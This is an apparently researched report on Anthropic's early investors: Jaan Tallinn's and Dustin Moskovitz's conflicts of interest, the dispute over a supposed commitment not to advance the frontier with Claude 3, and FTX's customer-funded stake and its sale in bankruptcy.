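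The press wrote a great deal about Tallinn when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The reports by NDTV Profit, Mint, CzechCrunch and Ámbito contain no new statement from him about the listing, and much of what seems to be his comment on it is years old.

| Remark in the listing coverage | Printed by | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity has a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century | NDTV Profit, Mint | A 2020 interview with CNBC, in which he drew on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord |
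| Anthropic's founding was "proliferation" | CzechCrunch, crediting the Wall Street Journal | Semafor, April 2023 |
| He invests in AI companies to be there and talk to people | CzechCrunch | An undated interview with Äripäev; Delovye Vedomosti printed a similar remark in October 2025 |

Tallinn made the "proliferation" remark when Anthropic was a far smaller company and he was explaining his doubts about having backed it at all. It is the easiest of his remarks to misread, because in an article about a man who has just made billions, it sounds like a confession prompted by the money.

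### Whether shares make criticism harder

In 2025, Ellen suggested to Tallinn that investing in a company can make it socially harder to speak out about it afterwards, and Tallinn agreed. Ellen also proposed that he publish any specific concerns about a startup before investing, so that engineers considering jobs there could take them into account. Tallinn did not commit to this. He said that outside AI he could hardly remember worrying that a startup would do more harm than good.

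Tallinn turned down a board seat at Anthropic, which left him freer to speak about the company because directors have legal duties to it. A small shareholder can generally say what he likes. Still, his shares give him a reason to want Anthropic to do well. He said on Manifold that financial interest is the most obvious reason people dismiss the dangers of AI, and his own financial interest is larger than that of almost anyone he might have meant.

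Tallinn has continued to take the risks of AI seriously while holding Anthropic shares. He backed the pause letter, called for a cap on computing power and supported a 2025 statement against building superintelligence without broad agreement from scientists and the public. A strict cap in 2023 could have prevented the models that later made his stake so valuable. A looser cap might have protected Anthropic from new competitors, but that doesn't seem to have been his aim, since he also doubted that Anthropic should be doing the work.

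It is harder to judge whether Tallinn's stake has affected his criticism of Anthropic by name. His sharpest remarks about the company are from 2023, when the stake was worth a small fraction of what it is now. In 2026 he directed his warnings at the industry, governments and the race between companies, and mostly praised Anthropic itself. Owning the shares may have made him less critical. He may also have approved of the Mythos delay, or been reluctant to attack people he has known for years.

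His comments on other companies suggest that money is not the main reason, since he seems to be polite about AI companies in general, whether or not he owns part of them. He spoke on Manifold of his "respect" for Hassabis, although he has had no stake in DeepMind since 2014. He was only slightly cooler about OpenAI, in which he never invested. He called it "mostly a Sam show", referring to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and added that he couldn't see much of what went on there.

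Taavet Hinrikus, another Estonian shareholder and a founder of the payments company Wise, has been blunter. He said in a television interview shortly before the listing that Anthropic was developing its capabilities very quickly but hadn't put as much energy into safeguards, according to ERR News' *Wise founder*. Owning shares clearly doesn't rule out criticizing the company, though his criticism was mild and he describes himself as more optimistic than Tallinn.

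Owning shares can also make a person's criticism less believable. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity, gave up his stock when he resigned. A Fortune (2026) commentary praised him for this because nobody could then accuse him of standing to make millions. Tallinn, as a shareholder, lacks that protection. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," which means advertising its products by stressing their dangers, and they could accuse Tallinn of the same when he warns about the power of AI. The charge fits his general warnings better than his policy proposals, because a company gains little from advertising that leads governments to restrict its product.

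## Dustin Moskovitz's investment and what he was told

Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic raise the same doubt as Tallinn's, which matters to more people in his case because he funds much of the research meant to make AI safe. He joined the Series A in May 2021 and has said far less about it than Tallinn has. At some point he came to believe that Anthropic had committed not to release products that advance beyond the most capable existing AI systems. Dario Amodei probably voiced that intention in Anthropic's first two years, but there is no evidence that it was a condition of Moskovitz's investment.

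### What is known about the purchase

Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 to start Asana, which makes software for managing work. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a short biography, lists him and his wife, Cari Tuna, as the organization's main funders. The couple founded Good Ventures, the foundation through which they do much of their giving.

The size of Moskovitz's investment is undisclosed, and reports differ on whether he invested personally or through Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's announcement suggests he invested personally. It listed him by name and also listed a charity, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, so it probably would have listed Open Philanthropy had that been the investor.

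Moskovitz's own wording is consistent with a personal investment. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he said, "I'm a board observer at Anthropic and we are early donors to OpenAI." He used the singular for Anthropic and the plural for the donations he and Tuna had made. This is weak evidence, because he was speaking casually and an observer (who may attend board meetings but not vote) is always one person. "Through Open Philanthropy" could also mean only that its staff looked at the deal for him. It matters who bought the shares because a charity has to use the gains for charity, while an individual can spend them however he likes.

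Moskovitz began worrying about AI later than Tallinn did. He told Stratechery that he had been investing in AI since 2012, starting with Vicarious, and at that time dismissed the fears of effective altruists as science fiction. He assumed that developers would keep a powerful system on isolated computers and turn it off if anything went wrong, but he said the first thing they do is connect it to the internet.

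Moskovitz was still skeptical of language models when OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019. He thought they couldn't do mathematics and would never scale. He later reviewed such statements and found that he had been wrong. By his account, he spent the five years before the interview watching AI develop and becoming convinced that he had to focus on it, which means he bought the Anthropic shares near the start of that period. He did not explain the purchase in the interview, but he may have made it partly as an AI investor and partly as a donor who had started to take the danger of AI seriously.

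### Karnofsky's position

One claim is that Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, and he was well placed to do so. Fortune (2025) reports that Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna in 2017 and sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. He had known Dario since at least 2011, when both were on the phone call with Tallinn. By February 2025 he was working at Anthropic.

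It is plausible but unconfirmed that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to buy Anthropic shares. Moskovitz did not mention Karnofsky to Stratechery, and he said he changed his mind about AI after checking his own predictions. The two very likely discussed Anthropic, since Karnofsky was helping to decide how to spend Moskovitz's money on AI risk, but only a first-hand account could show whether Karnofsky recommended the shares.

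If Karnofsky did recommend the investment, he was advising a donor to put money into a company his wife had co-founded and was helping to run. Founders normally own a lot of stock, so his household would have gained from the investment. He would also have been one of the best-informed advisers Moskovitz could have found, since he had watched OpenAI from its board while Anthropic's founders worked there and fell out with its management. The usual remedy for such a conflict of interest is to have someone without family ties evaluate the deal as well, but it isn't known whether Moskovitz did that.

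Karnofsky, who helped build Moskovitz's program of AI grants, now works for Anthropic, the company whose shares Moskovitz bought. His later job doesn't show what he did in 2021.

### "Meaningfully," and "with a launch"

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 and said the largest, Opus, outperformed its competitors on most common tests. This surprised many people who followed AI safety, because they had understood that Anthropic would build powerful models for research but leave it to others to release the most powerful ones.

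Moskovitz was among those who had the impression that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." He said so in a public remark that is no longer online, but others had copied the quoted phrase.

People often left out two qualifications when they repeated the phrase. "Meaningfully" allows a small advance. "With a launch" limits the commitment to releases, so Anthropic could train a model better than anyone else's as long as it did not put that model on the market first. Within weeks people were discussing a supposed promise never to advance the state of the art, and some critics concluded that Amodei had lied to an investor. Moskovitz's surviving words don't support either claim. In them he doesn't say who told him or when, although others in the discussion named Amodei as the source.

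The restriction to launches fits Moskovitz's view of competition. When Stratechery's Ben Thompson suggested that early fears about releasing GPT-2 now looked quaint, Moskovitz answered that nobody had expected that model to take over the world. He said the danger was that its release sped up the race, and called it "the starting gun." A laboratory that releases models only to match what its competitors have already released gives them less reason to hurry. It can still study dangerous behavior in its best models and earn money from the second-best ones.

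Several other people have described their understanding of Anthropic's policy. The fullest account is from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who said he had discussed the policy with Amodei at some length.

| Person | When they formed the impression | What they understood |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | Unknown | A commitment not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch |
| Gwern | Late October 2022 | Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and let others move first |
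| Nishad Singh of FTX, according to a critic of Anthropic | Unknown | The same as Moskovitz |
| Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher | Before he joined in 2023 | Anthropic would think carefully about releases, and advance capabilities for the sake of safety work |

It is unclear whether Moskovitz invested because of this assurance. Gwern's conversation took place about 17 months after the Series A closed. Participants in the 2024 discussion asked when Moskovitz had spoken with Amodei, but no answer is on record. He may have heard the assurance before he invested, or at a board meeting two years later.

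### What Anthropic said in public

Anthropic's public statements were softer than any promise not to advance the frontier. In an early interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Dario Amodei said that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than other organizations were building, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. He was describing what he thought would be wise and did not set a rule about releases.

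In a March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it needed large models because some safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, but that it had to study them without speeding up the spread of dangerous technology. It said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and gave Claude as an example. It had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

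Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is the best evidence that the intention was real, because the company gave something up by waiting. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and won an enormous audience, Anthropic had already had an unreleased rival model for months. Gwern, explaining why he had believed what he was told, pointed out that the first two public versions of Claude were also weaker overall than GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3.

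But in a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Some readers concluded that Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz, since a company can't both pull away from its competitors and avoid advancing the frontier.

Gwern argued that Anthropic could be permanently ahead of everyone except one competitor without ever launching the best product. In his scenario, only two companies can afford to train the best models, and both keep improvements in reserve. If a newcomer spent $10 billion catching up, the leaders would cut prices or release a better model they had held back, so newcomers wouldn't try. He compared this to Intel and AMD, which for years shared the market for computer processors. The two statements could therefore both be true, though this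 seems a strained reading of the deck. "Anyone" normally includes OpenAI, and it is hard to picture a startup asking for a billion dollars while planning always to sell the second-best product.

In September 2023, after those statements and before Claude 3's release, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building or releasing more capable models. The policy allowed Anthropic to be the first to release a more powerful system if its safety measures were good enough. Defenders said in 2024 that this had made the company's position clear. Critics replied that the policy did not mention any change, and that someone who already believed in the older restriction could read it as an additional limit. Gwern said he should have read the policy more carefully.

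### Did Claude 3 break it?

It is hard to say whether Claude 3 Opus advanced the frontier "meaningfully." In its announcement, Anthropic mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was then a year old. It acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. In one compilation of published results, the November 2023 version of Turbo beat Opus on every test given to both. Turbo also scored higher on a separate set of 267 word puzzles, 31.0 to 27.3.

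The main exception was GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Opus got about 50 percent, while people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65 to 75 percent. Nobody had published a result for the newer GPT-4 Turbo versions, so the comparison was incomplete. Many users also found Opus better than GPT-4 at programming and writing. The person who compiled the results first said that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it for a day, he still thought so, but said it advanced the frontier at least a little.

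On those results, Anthropic could defend the launch as consistent with the literal terms Moskovitz had described. That defense was awkward because the company's announcement said Opus was "leading the frontier of general intelligence." If this was true, Anthropic had done what several people thought it had ruled out. Even if the claim was exaggerated and Opus only matched rival models, headlines saying it had taken the lead could push competitors to respond and start a race.

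The objectors complained mainly about honesty, because people had taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it, partly because they believed it would hold back. Not all of the objectors thought the release was dangerous. In an informal poll, most respondents in that community did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. One argument was that strong competition limits the profits any single AI company can expect, which makes each company less attractive to investors.

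### Promise, intention or misunderstanding

Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety work for weaknesses, attributed the affair to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. He said he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and had never heard anyone describe such a commitment. Another participant replied that a different employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger thought the employee was describing the same general thoughts about strategy that he himself remembered.

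Some employees later told a participant in the dispute that it had never been an explicit commitment but may have been what the company was trying to do in practice at the time. Someone who asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art wrote that the company said no, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This second-hand account, if accurate, rules out such a policy in 2024 but doesn't establish what Amodei told people in 2022.

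"Stated intention" fits this evidence best. A pure misunderstanding is unlikely, because Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people and both came away with the same fairly specific idea that the restriction applied to releases and not to research. Anthropic's handling of the first Claude also matches that idea. To call it a promise in the stronger sense, we would need some sign that Amodei meant to bind the company, and there is no contract, public pledge or dated message showing this. Moskovitz's use of the word "commitment" is some evidence of one, but it is his description of what he heard.

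Amodei lied only if he knew when he spoke that Anthropic would not act as he described, and the company's decision to keep Claude off the market in 2022 counts against that. He could easily have changed his mind after ChatGPT, when being second-best came to look like a much greater disadvantage. But he and the company handled the change badly by leaving the old impression in place. They knew by the spring of 2024 at the latest that a major shareholder had described a commitment, and a short public statement that the strategy had changed would have answered him. Their silence was convenient, since people worried about AI were more willing to work for a laboratory they thought was holding back.

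Moskovitz had no way to enforce what he thought he had been told. An investor who wants to rely on a promise about releases can ask for it in writing, as a covenant in the share purchase agreement. A less formal promise depends on the founder's memory and goodwill, and on circumstances staying roughly the same.

### What he has said since

In the 2025 Stratechery interview, Moskovitz brought up his role at Anthropic himself as an example of something he found difficult, but he did not accuse the company of breaking its word. He said that a company that creates new capabilities may be creating dangerous ones, and that even pure safety research carries that risk. He mentioned interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and compared it to biological research that can serve both medicine and weapons. He said he and his colleagues talk about this a lot, and "I don't feel super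 resolved on" it.

This is close to Tallinn's "sign uncertainty," although Moskovitz sounded less troubled. When Thompson argued that effective altruists underestimate how complicated the world is and how strongly companies compete, Moskovitz answered that he chaired Open Philanthropy, had a business background and was in the boardroom at Anthropic, and that a group like this was "not quite that naive." He seemed to regard this combination of roles, which critics see as a conflict, as a reason to trust the group's judgment.

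Thompson also objected that Moskovitz was enabling all effective altruists by giving them millions. Moskovitz replied that the movement has no central organization to fund, and that he and his colleagues pay particular groups to do particular things. He said outsiders treat the movement as a single body when its members fight with each other. As an example, he said that those who want to pause AI development are a subgroup and that he was "not on that letter." Tallinn's Future of Life Institute had organized the best-known letter calling for a pause, so two of Anthropic's first safety-minded investors were on different sides of it.

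That answer is a fair reply to people who think effective altruism controls Anthropic, or that Moskovitz speaks for the whole movement. It is less useful against critics inside the movement, who revived the dispute over the frontier in 2025. They cited Moskovitz's old remark as evidence that Amodei couldn't be trusted, and urged Anthropic's employees to demand an explanation. They also claimed that some people who had received the assurance now thought Amodei had broken it. They did not say that Moskovitz was one of them, and he was still attending Anthropic's board meetings.

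Moskovitz told Thompson that he doubted any laboratory had much of a lasting technical lead. The possible exception was coding agents, AI systems that write software with little help, if Anthropic "decided to keep the next generation for themselves" and built something with it. That possibility complicates the case for holding models back. A company that doesn't release the best model avoids setting off a race, but it also keeps that model for its own use, so people who fear a concentration of power might prefer a release.

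### Funding safety research while owning part of a laboratory

Moskovitz has a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy is among the largest funders of work on AI risk, and some of that work could affect what Anthropic is worth. A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job calls for impartial judgment stands to gain from one of the possible answers, even if they act in good faith and decide correctly.

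An Anthropic shareholder who makes grants might receive two excellent proposals. One group wants to develop better methods of testing models, which Anthropic could use for free. Another wants to campaign for a legal limit on the size of new models, which might cut the company's expected profits. If the shareholder funded only the first, outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was based entirely on the merits.

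The effects on applicants may matter more, because they don't require Moskovitz to do anything. Researchers who depend on Open Philanthropy for their salaries know that its main funder owns Anthropic stock and that one of Open Philanthropy's founders now works at Anthropic. They may soften a criticism of the company or choose another subject, even if Moskovitz would gladly have funded the harsher version. In a small field with few other large donors, that could distort what gets published without showing up in grant records.

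Policy work creates similar overlaps. Moskovitz said he and his colleagues had been involved in the debate over American limits on chip exports, which restrict China's access to the hardware for training large models. Someone who expects powerful AI soon, as he does, has a serious security argument for those limits, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He said most of the regulation his side had worked for had "gotten nowhere," so lobbying would have been a poor way to raise the value of the shares.

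Several things make bias less likely. Moskovitz was giving money to groups concerned about AI years before Anthropic existed, and his fortune came from Facebook, so he hardly needed the gains. Open Philanthropy also had ties to Anthropic that did not depend on his shares, including a board seat for one of its staff, Luke Muehlhauser. Moskovitz also has other business interests in AI. He told Stratechery that Asana sells features built on AI models and has leading AI laboratories among its customers, so a slower industry could cost him money there too.

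Moskovitz said he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but lacked the time to argue his side. This suggests that the staff made decisions he didn't like, which is some protection against a donor's financial interests. But he stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025 partly to have that time, which may weaken the protection.

### The reported transfer to a nonprofit

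In 2025 Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. No first-hand source confirms the transfer. He did not mention it when he discussed the tension in his position with Stratechery that October, although it would have been an obvious thing to bring up. He may have thought it too technical for the conversation, or it may not have happened yet.

How easily anyone could check would depend on the type of vehicle. An American private foundation has to publish a yearly tax return that includes its investments, so a holding of that size should be visible there. Some other nonprofits disclose much less. A donor-advised fund holds money that a donor has given away but can still recommend grants from, and it usually appears in public filings only as part of a larger pool.

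If the figure is right, it also gives a rough estimate of the undisclosed sum he invested. At $56.09 a share, the price in Anthropic's March 2025 round, a $500 million stake would have been about 8.9 million shares, which would have cost $23 million at the Series A price. At $140.97, the price in the next round, it would have been about 3.5 million shares, which would have cost $9 million. The estimate assumes that he bought all his shares in the Series A and moved them all. He may have kept some, in which case he invested more.

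A real transfer of the shares to a charity would remove the simplest part of the conflict. A charity can't legally use its money to enrich the people who run it, so Moskovitz would no longer gain personally when those shares rose, and he could truthfully say so when he argued about AI policy.

It would do little about the rest. If the nonprofit pays for AI safety work, its budget now depends on the price of Anthropic stock, and a 1 percent fall in a $500 million holding takes away $5 million it could have granted. A person who wouldn't distort his judgment to buy a bigger house might still do it to fund more research he believes could save lives. That motive is better, but it would bias him in the same direction and is easier to excuse.

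Much would depend on who controls the vehicle. If Moskovitz and Tuna choose its directors, they also decide when to sell the shares and where the proceeds go. It would help more to give those decisions to people who have no role in AI grants, or to sell the stake and buy something unrelated to AI. Neither step would change how applicants see the ties between the two organizations, or what Moskovitz learns as an observer on Anthropic's board and must keep confidential.

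## Sam Bankman-Fried's $500 million of non-voting shares

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million Series B and received non-voting shares but no board seat. The money came from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, who had not agreed to invest it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the managers of its estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion to help repay its creditors.

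### An agreement from October 2021

Customers traded cryptocurrency on FTX, while its sister firm, Alameda Research, traded for its own profit. The Anthropic shares belonged to Alameda's venture capital arm, Alameda Research Ventures, though news reports usually call the stake an FTX investment.

Coinlive dates the investment to 2021 and Forkast to 2022. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), a contract from the bankruptcy, suggests that both are partly right. Clifton Bay Investments was called Alameda Research Ventures before the collapse. The documents governing its stake include an "M-SAFE" dated October 5, 2021, and a purchase agreement that the parties amended in March 2022 and again on April 27, two days before Anthropic announced the Series B.

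Under a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity," the investor pays first and gets shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The M-SAFE was presumably a variant. So Bankman-Fried's side had apparently committed to Anthropic little more than four months after the Series A, and its claim turned into Series B shares the following spring. The payment date is less certain.

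Investors who pay early through a SAFE often get a discount, but Alameda doesn't seem to have had one. The estate later sold about 44.5 million shares in all, so the $500 million investment works out at $11.23 a share, the same as the Series B price.

### What Bankman-Fried wanted

Bankman-Fried did not explain the investment when Anthropic announced it, and the company quoted only Dario and Daniela Amodei. His reasons have to be inferred from what else he did with his money, and that evidence supports both a safety motive and a financial one.

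Bankman-Fried backed several efforts to reduce the danger that powerful AI could wipe out humanity, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Nishad Singh reportedly had the same impression of Anthropic's release policy as Moskovitz, so people around Bankman-Fried had probably discussed the company's safety strategy.

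But he bought the shares through a venture capital arm that was also making large investments with no connection to AI safety. In April 2022 it put $300 million into K5 Global, a venture capital firm. Alameda also paid more than $550 million to Genesis Digital Assets, a cryptocurrency mining company. Given investments of that size, he didn't need a special reason to spend $500 million on a promising AI company. He may have thought Anthropic would be both safer than its competitors and very valuable.

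The displacement argument is weaker for Bankman-Fried's investment than for Tallinn's. His $500 million made up about 71 percent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. If other investors would have supplied half of it, he still added $250 million, twice the entire Series A. Given the reluctance Newcomer described, venture firms probably would not have supplied even half in 2022. Bankman-Fried probably did more than any other early investor to speed Anthropic up.

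### A large stake without votes

Non-voting shares carry a claim on a company's value but no vote on its directors. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said that holders of Series B stock have no voting rights. Tallinn has also said that FTX bought non-voting shares.

The stake was about 13.56 percent of Anthropic at the time of the investment, according to Coin360. When FTX collapsed, some effective altruists asked online whether FTX controlled Anthropic and, if so, who would take over that control. Even if the shares had carried votes, a stake of that size would not have given FTX control, but FTX would have been a significant voter, and a bankruptcy official would then have taken over its votes.

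After FTX collapsed, Dario Amodei reportedly said that he liked Bankman-Fried's interest in AI safety but had seen enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei gave this explanation after the fraud was widely known, and it reflected well on his judgment. The terms are consistent with it but don't prove it. Israel's statement covers the whole Series B, so Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research would have had no votes from the shares they bought in that round either. Israel also said that Google and Amazon, which invested later, held no voting shares. Anthropic may have wanted to keep votes away from large outside investors in general. But Bankman-Fried's side supplied 86 percent of the round, so the company could have designed the whole class of shares around him.

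Alameda's stake was also almost seven times the 2 percent limit that Anthropic reportedly wanted for venture firms. If Anthropic already had that aim in 2022, issuing non-voting shares was a way to accept the money without giving up control.

Bankman-Fried could still have had informal influence. Anthropic was small and would soon need more money, so its founders had good reason to listen to the person who had supplied most of their funding. He lost that advantage within seven months, when his companies failed. No decision at Anthropic is publicly known to have resulted from his influence.

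### The customers' deposits

FTX's customers sent much of their money to bank accounts that belonged to Alameda companies. At Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in New York, prosecutors called Peter Easton, an accounting professor, to trace the money. CoinDesk's *‘Oh, Yes’: Accounting Prof Says Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX Definitely Mishandled Customers' Money* (2023) reports Easton's testimony that by June 2022 FTX had about $2 billion available to cover more than $11 billion in customer deposits.

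*Limited Objection*, a court filing by FTX customers Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024), includes part of the trial transcript as an attachment. On October 18, 2023, prosecutors showed the jury a message in which Bankman-Fried told colleagues that they had to wire $500 million to Anthropic from an Alameda Research Ventures account. Easton then traced the payment back to customer money. That money had passed through a series of Alameda accounts that received deposits, and $500 million of it had gone to an Alameda account that held no customer money, from which Alameda paid Anthropic.

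Tracing is harder when an account mixes customer money with other money, because nobody can say which dollars paid for what. Easton therefore calculated the minimum amount of customer money in each payment. If a payment was *P* and all the other money that had come in was *O*, at least *P* − *O* must have come from customers. The table applies that calculation to the amounts he gave the jury.

| Investment | Payment | Other money that could have covered it | Least that came from customers |
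|---|---|---|---|
| SkyBridge Capital | $45 million | $18 million | $27 million (60%) |
| K5 Global | $300 million | $127 million | $173 million (58%) |
| Genesis Digital Assets, larger payment | $550.9 million | $57.4 million | $493.5 million (90%) |
| Dave Inc. | $100 million | $2.4 million | $97.6 million (98%) |
| Anthropic | $500 million | None mentioned | $500 million (100%) |

The Anthropic payment was the clearest of the five because Easton described the whole sum as customer funds and mentioned no other source. He did not suggest that Anthropic knew the money came from customers.

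In the exchange that followed, over exhibits about political donations, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Mark Cohen, told the judge that he had no objection to Easton's tracing analysis. This allowed the jury to hear the analysis but did not mean that Bankman-Fried accepted its conclusions. Kavuri and colleagues, who were trying to establish a claim to the stake, summarize his October 31 testimony as an admission that customer deposits had paid for the shares.

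The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023. According to Easton's evidence, most of the money that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds came from FTX's customers, without their knowledge.

### A dispute over who owned the shares

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, its property becomes part of an estate, which its managers use to pay creditors under a court's supervision. FTX, Alameda and about a hundred related companies filed in November 2022, and the Anthropic shares went into the estate.

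The shares didn't look like a great asset at first. In the online discussion after FTX's collapse, one participant expected them to be very hard to sell for anything like what FTX had paid. Another pointed out that if the shares had lost value, the estate might try to recover the money from Anthropic by arguing that an insolvent FTX had overpaid for ideological reasons. Anthropic would then have had to defend a claim for most of the money it had raised. The rise in the share price made such a claim pointless, because the estate could sell at a profit.

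The estate explored selling the shares in June 2023 but, according to Forkast, paused the sale by the end of the month. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic that autumn. On February 3, 2024, the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell.

Kavuri and colleagues argued that, under FTX's terms of service, customers still owned what they had deposited. If customers' property had paid for the shares, they said, the shares belonged to customers too, and the estate had no right to sell them. They also objected to private sales to undisclosed buyers at undisclosed prices. They asked for advance notice, a separate account for the proceeds and the right to make a "credit bid," in which a creditor offers some of what it is owed in place of cash.

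The first objection mattered because customers could claim the entire profit if they owned the shares, but would have to share it with other creditors if the estate owned them.

Judge John Dorsey allowed the sale after the lawyers added language about creditors' rights to the order, Coinlive reports. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for FTX, compared the sale to "selling everything and putting the money in the bank." The compromise appears to have let the estate sell first and leave the dispute over ownership for later. That dispute had also become less urgent. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that an FTX lawyer said in January that the estate expected to repay customers in full. It cited the Anthropic stake and rising cryptocurrency prices as reasons FTX had less need to sue former insiders for money.

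### Two sales, $1.34 billion

FTX sold its stake in two parts. The $884 million that Mathews and Goldman report as the price of the stake came from the first sale, which Data Center Dynamics describes as two-thirds of the holding. *FTX Sells Remaining Anthropic Shares for $450 Million* (Lazurek, 2024) reported the sale of the rest on June 2.

| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Agreement of March 22, 2024 | Reported by June 2, 2024 |
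| Shares | 29,465,891 | About 15 million |
| Price per share | $30.0045 | About $30 |
| Proceeds | $884.1 million | About $452 million |
| Largest buyer | ATIC Third International Investment Company, $500 million | G Squared, $135 million |

The share counts confirm that the two sales covered the whole holding. $500 million bought about 44.5 million shares at the Series B price. The first sale left just over 15 million, and the estate sold that many in the second.

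The shares sold for a total of about $1.336 billion, 2.67 times the original $500 million. The $884 million figure covers only part of that total and would give a multiple of 1.77. Dilution had reduced the stake from 13.56 percent to about 7.8 percent of Anthropic by then, so the sale prices implied a valuation of roughly $17 billion for the whole company.

That profit was small compared with the losses at FTX. In June 2022, deposits exceeded available money by more than $9 billion, about seven times what the estate eventually got for the shares.

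### The new owners

ATIC belongs to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. ATIC spent $500 million, the same amount Alameda had paid for the entire stake, on 37 percent of it, or about 2.9 percent of Anthropic. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had worked before starting Alameda, spent $100 million, and funds run by Fidelity spent $45 million. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reports that G Squared, the largest buyer in the second sale, is a venture capital firm.

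A few of the 24 buyers in the first sale had public purposes. The Ford Foundation, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network together bought about $7.5 million of shares, less than 1 percent of the sale. Constitutional AI Governance Fund 2 bought another $18 million. The fund's name suggests an interest in how Anthropic is run but isn't evidence of what its investors wanted.

The estate had little reason to look for owners who worried about AI. The contract let it pursue whatever transaction would bring in the most money. Until the court approved the sale, the estate could bring in new buyers at a higher price and cut the allocations of those paying less, unless they raised their offers. All 24 buyers paid the same price. Clifton Bay Investments also provided for Anthropic's consent to the transfers where Anthropic's own agreements required it, so Anthropic may have been able to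 reject a buyer. Bankman-Fried had no right to do so. Six days after the first agreement, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

An investor who buys shares so that a company will have safety-minded owners can later lose control of those shares. Bankman-Fried lost his through fraud, but divorce, debt or death can also pass shares to someone with different aims, who has no duty to follow the original owner's intentions. An investor who wants to prevent this has to transfer the shares to an organization with binding rules about who may own them and for what purpose.

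Each buyer had to accept the agreements that had bound Alameda, and the Series B shares still carried no votes, so a foreign government's fund could become a substantial shareholder without gaining any say over the directors. Amodei may have been thinking only of Bankman-Fried when he agreed to these terms, but they also protected Anthropic from later owners he couldn't have predicted.

On November 16, 2026, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a Fortune headline put Jane Street's expected gain from shares bought in the bankruptcy at $35 billion. This is hard to believe given the court filing, which shows that Jane Street bought 3,332,833 shares in the first sale, or about 33 million after the ten-for-one split of September 2026. For a gain that large, each share would have to be worth more than $1,000, compared with $58.90 in Anthropic's last private round. Jane Street may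 own many more Anthropic shares that it bought elsewhere, but the shares in the March 2024 contract cannot account for a $35 billion gain at any price near $58.90.

### What Bankman-Fried has said since

*Even in his final hour, Sam Bankman-Fried insisted FTX was a crisis* (Rowe, 2024) reports that at his sentencing on March 28, 2024, Bankman-Fried still blamed FTX's failure on a liquidity crisis, meaning that the company had enough assets but couldn't turn them into cash fast enough. The Anthropic shares illustrate the problem, since customers could ask for their deposits back at any time, while shares in a private company can take months to sell. That explains why FTX ran out of cash, but it doesn't show that he was entitled to buy the shares with customers' deposits.

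He later developed the argument in a report from prison. According to CryptoSlate's *Shocking prison report flouts claim FTX could have repaid customers*, he revalued Anthropic and FTX's other holdings at more recent prices and put the total at about $136 billion, against $25 billion in claims. He argued that everyone could have been repaid in full, in the same cryptocurrencies they had deposited. CryptoSlate called this "solvency by bull market" because the argument assumes that FTX could have kept its investments for years while customers waited.

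In April 2026, Bankman-Fried quoted a post on X about Alameda's early investment in Cursor, an AI coding company, and added "Many such cases," JBizNews' *Sam Bankman-Fried Highlights How His Early Bets In Anthropic, SpaceX, Cursor* reports. According to Coin360, he also complained that the lawyer who filed FTX for bankruptcy had called Anthropic worth "nothing." If the lawyer said that, it was a bad estimate, but the estate did not act on it. The estate held the shares for more than a year and sold them at a large profit.

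Bankman-Fried is right that the estate gave up a lot by selling in 2024. A year after the first sale, Anthropic was selling shares at $56.09, a price at which the stake would have been worth about $2.5 billion. At the price of the last private round, it would have been worth about $26 billion. The estate couldn't have known this. It owed money to people who had already waited more than a year, and keeping the shares would have made their repayment depend on one AI company.

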